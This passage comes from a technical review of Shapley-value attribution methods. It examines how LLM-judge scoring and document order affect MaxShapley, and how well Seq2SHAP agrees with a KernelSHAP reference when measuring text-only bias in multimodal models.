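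The version with stored results agreed with this reference most consistently as the number of symptoms varied. Since both versions estimate the same average values with equal noise, their agreement mainly shows how repeatable the scores are. Even a method that returned the true averages would not match this reference perfectly. A better reference would average many runs for each coalition and include the remaining uncertainty.

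Averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove some errors. In an example from Patel and colleagues, a judge model scored two answers with the same meaning at 0.3 and 1.0, and each score was identical in ten repeated runs. The first answer came from four relevant documents and the second from the same four plus an irrelevant one, so the irrelevant document appeared to contribute 0.7.

In a game with six documents, this contribution has a weight of 1/30 and adds only 0.02 to the irrelevant document's Shapley value. If the same contribution occurred when the document joined all five others, the weight would be 1/6 and it would add 0.12, which is most of an average document's share. The scores would still add up correctly. Rewording the answer without changing its meaning would reveal the problem, but repeating the judge's calls wouldn't.

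The order of the documents also matters. In a test with 30 questions, MaxShapley's Jaccard index was 0.12 higher when the relevant documents came first than when the order was random. The team therefore shuffles the documents before every call so that no document consistently benefits from its position, but each payoff then depends on a random order. If the payoff is meant to depend only on which documents are present, it needs to be averaged over several orders for each coalition.

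### An estimate as the reference

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues trained a network, Seq2SHAP, to predict Shapley values for individual words and image regions. It takes 0.13 seconds per example, compared with 23 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 coalitions. They use KernelSHAP as the reference because the examples have too many coalitions to enumerate routinely. One set of 32 examples had 802 players, or about 25 each, so 1,500 coalitions are less than 0.005% of the total for a typical example.

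On two benchmarks, Seq2SHAP's bias scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.989 and 0.991. This is good evidence that Seq2SHAP can replace KernelSHAP for calculating the bias score. It is much weaker evidence about individual words and regions, because the bias score averages over all words and regions, and Seq2SHAP is trained partly to match that score directly.

The team's own checks suggest that the KernelSHAP reference is too noisy for judging individual attributions. To check symmetry, they looked for pairs of players that contributed nearly the same amount to every coalition they tested. At the stricter of two tolerances, scores within a pair differed by 0.41 standard deviations of the example's scores for KernelSHAP and 0.19 for Seq2SHAP. There were only 38 pairs, and the players in them may not be exactly interchangeable. Still, Seq2SHAP may be more accurate than the reference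 in places, and those improvements would appear as errors when the two are compared.

Across nine models, the bias score was also higher on wrong answers than on right ones. But the benchmark consists of images that contradict common sense, so the text-only answer is usually wrong, and a model that stays close to it will usually be wrong too. Comparing the model's answer directly with its text-only answer might predict these mistakes without any Shapley values.

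Varying the number of image regions from 12 to about 71 hardly changed the ranking of examples by bias score, with rank correlations of at least 0.987. An exact check is therefore practical, because with words and regions grouped into 16 players, one GPU could compute exact Shapley values for about 28 examples in eight hours. Running KernelSHAP on the same groups with 1,500 coalitions would show how much of the disagreement within pairs comes from sampling.
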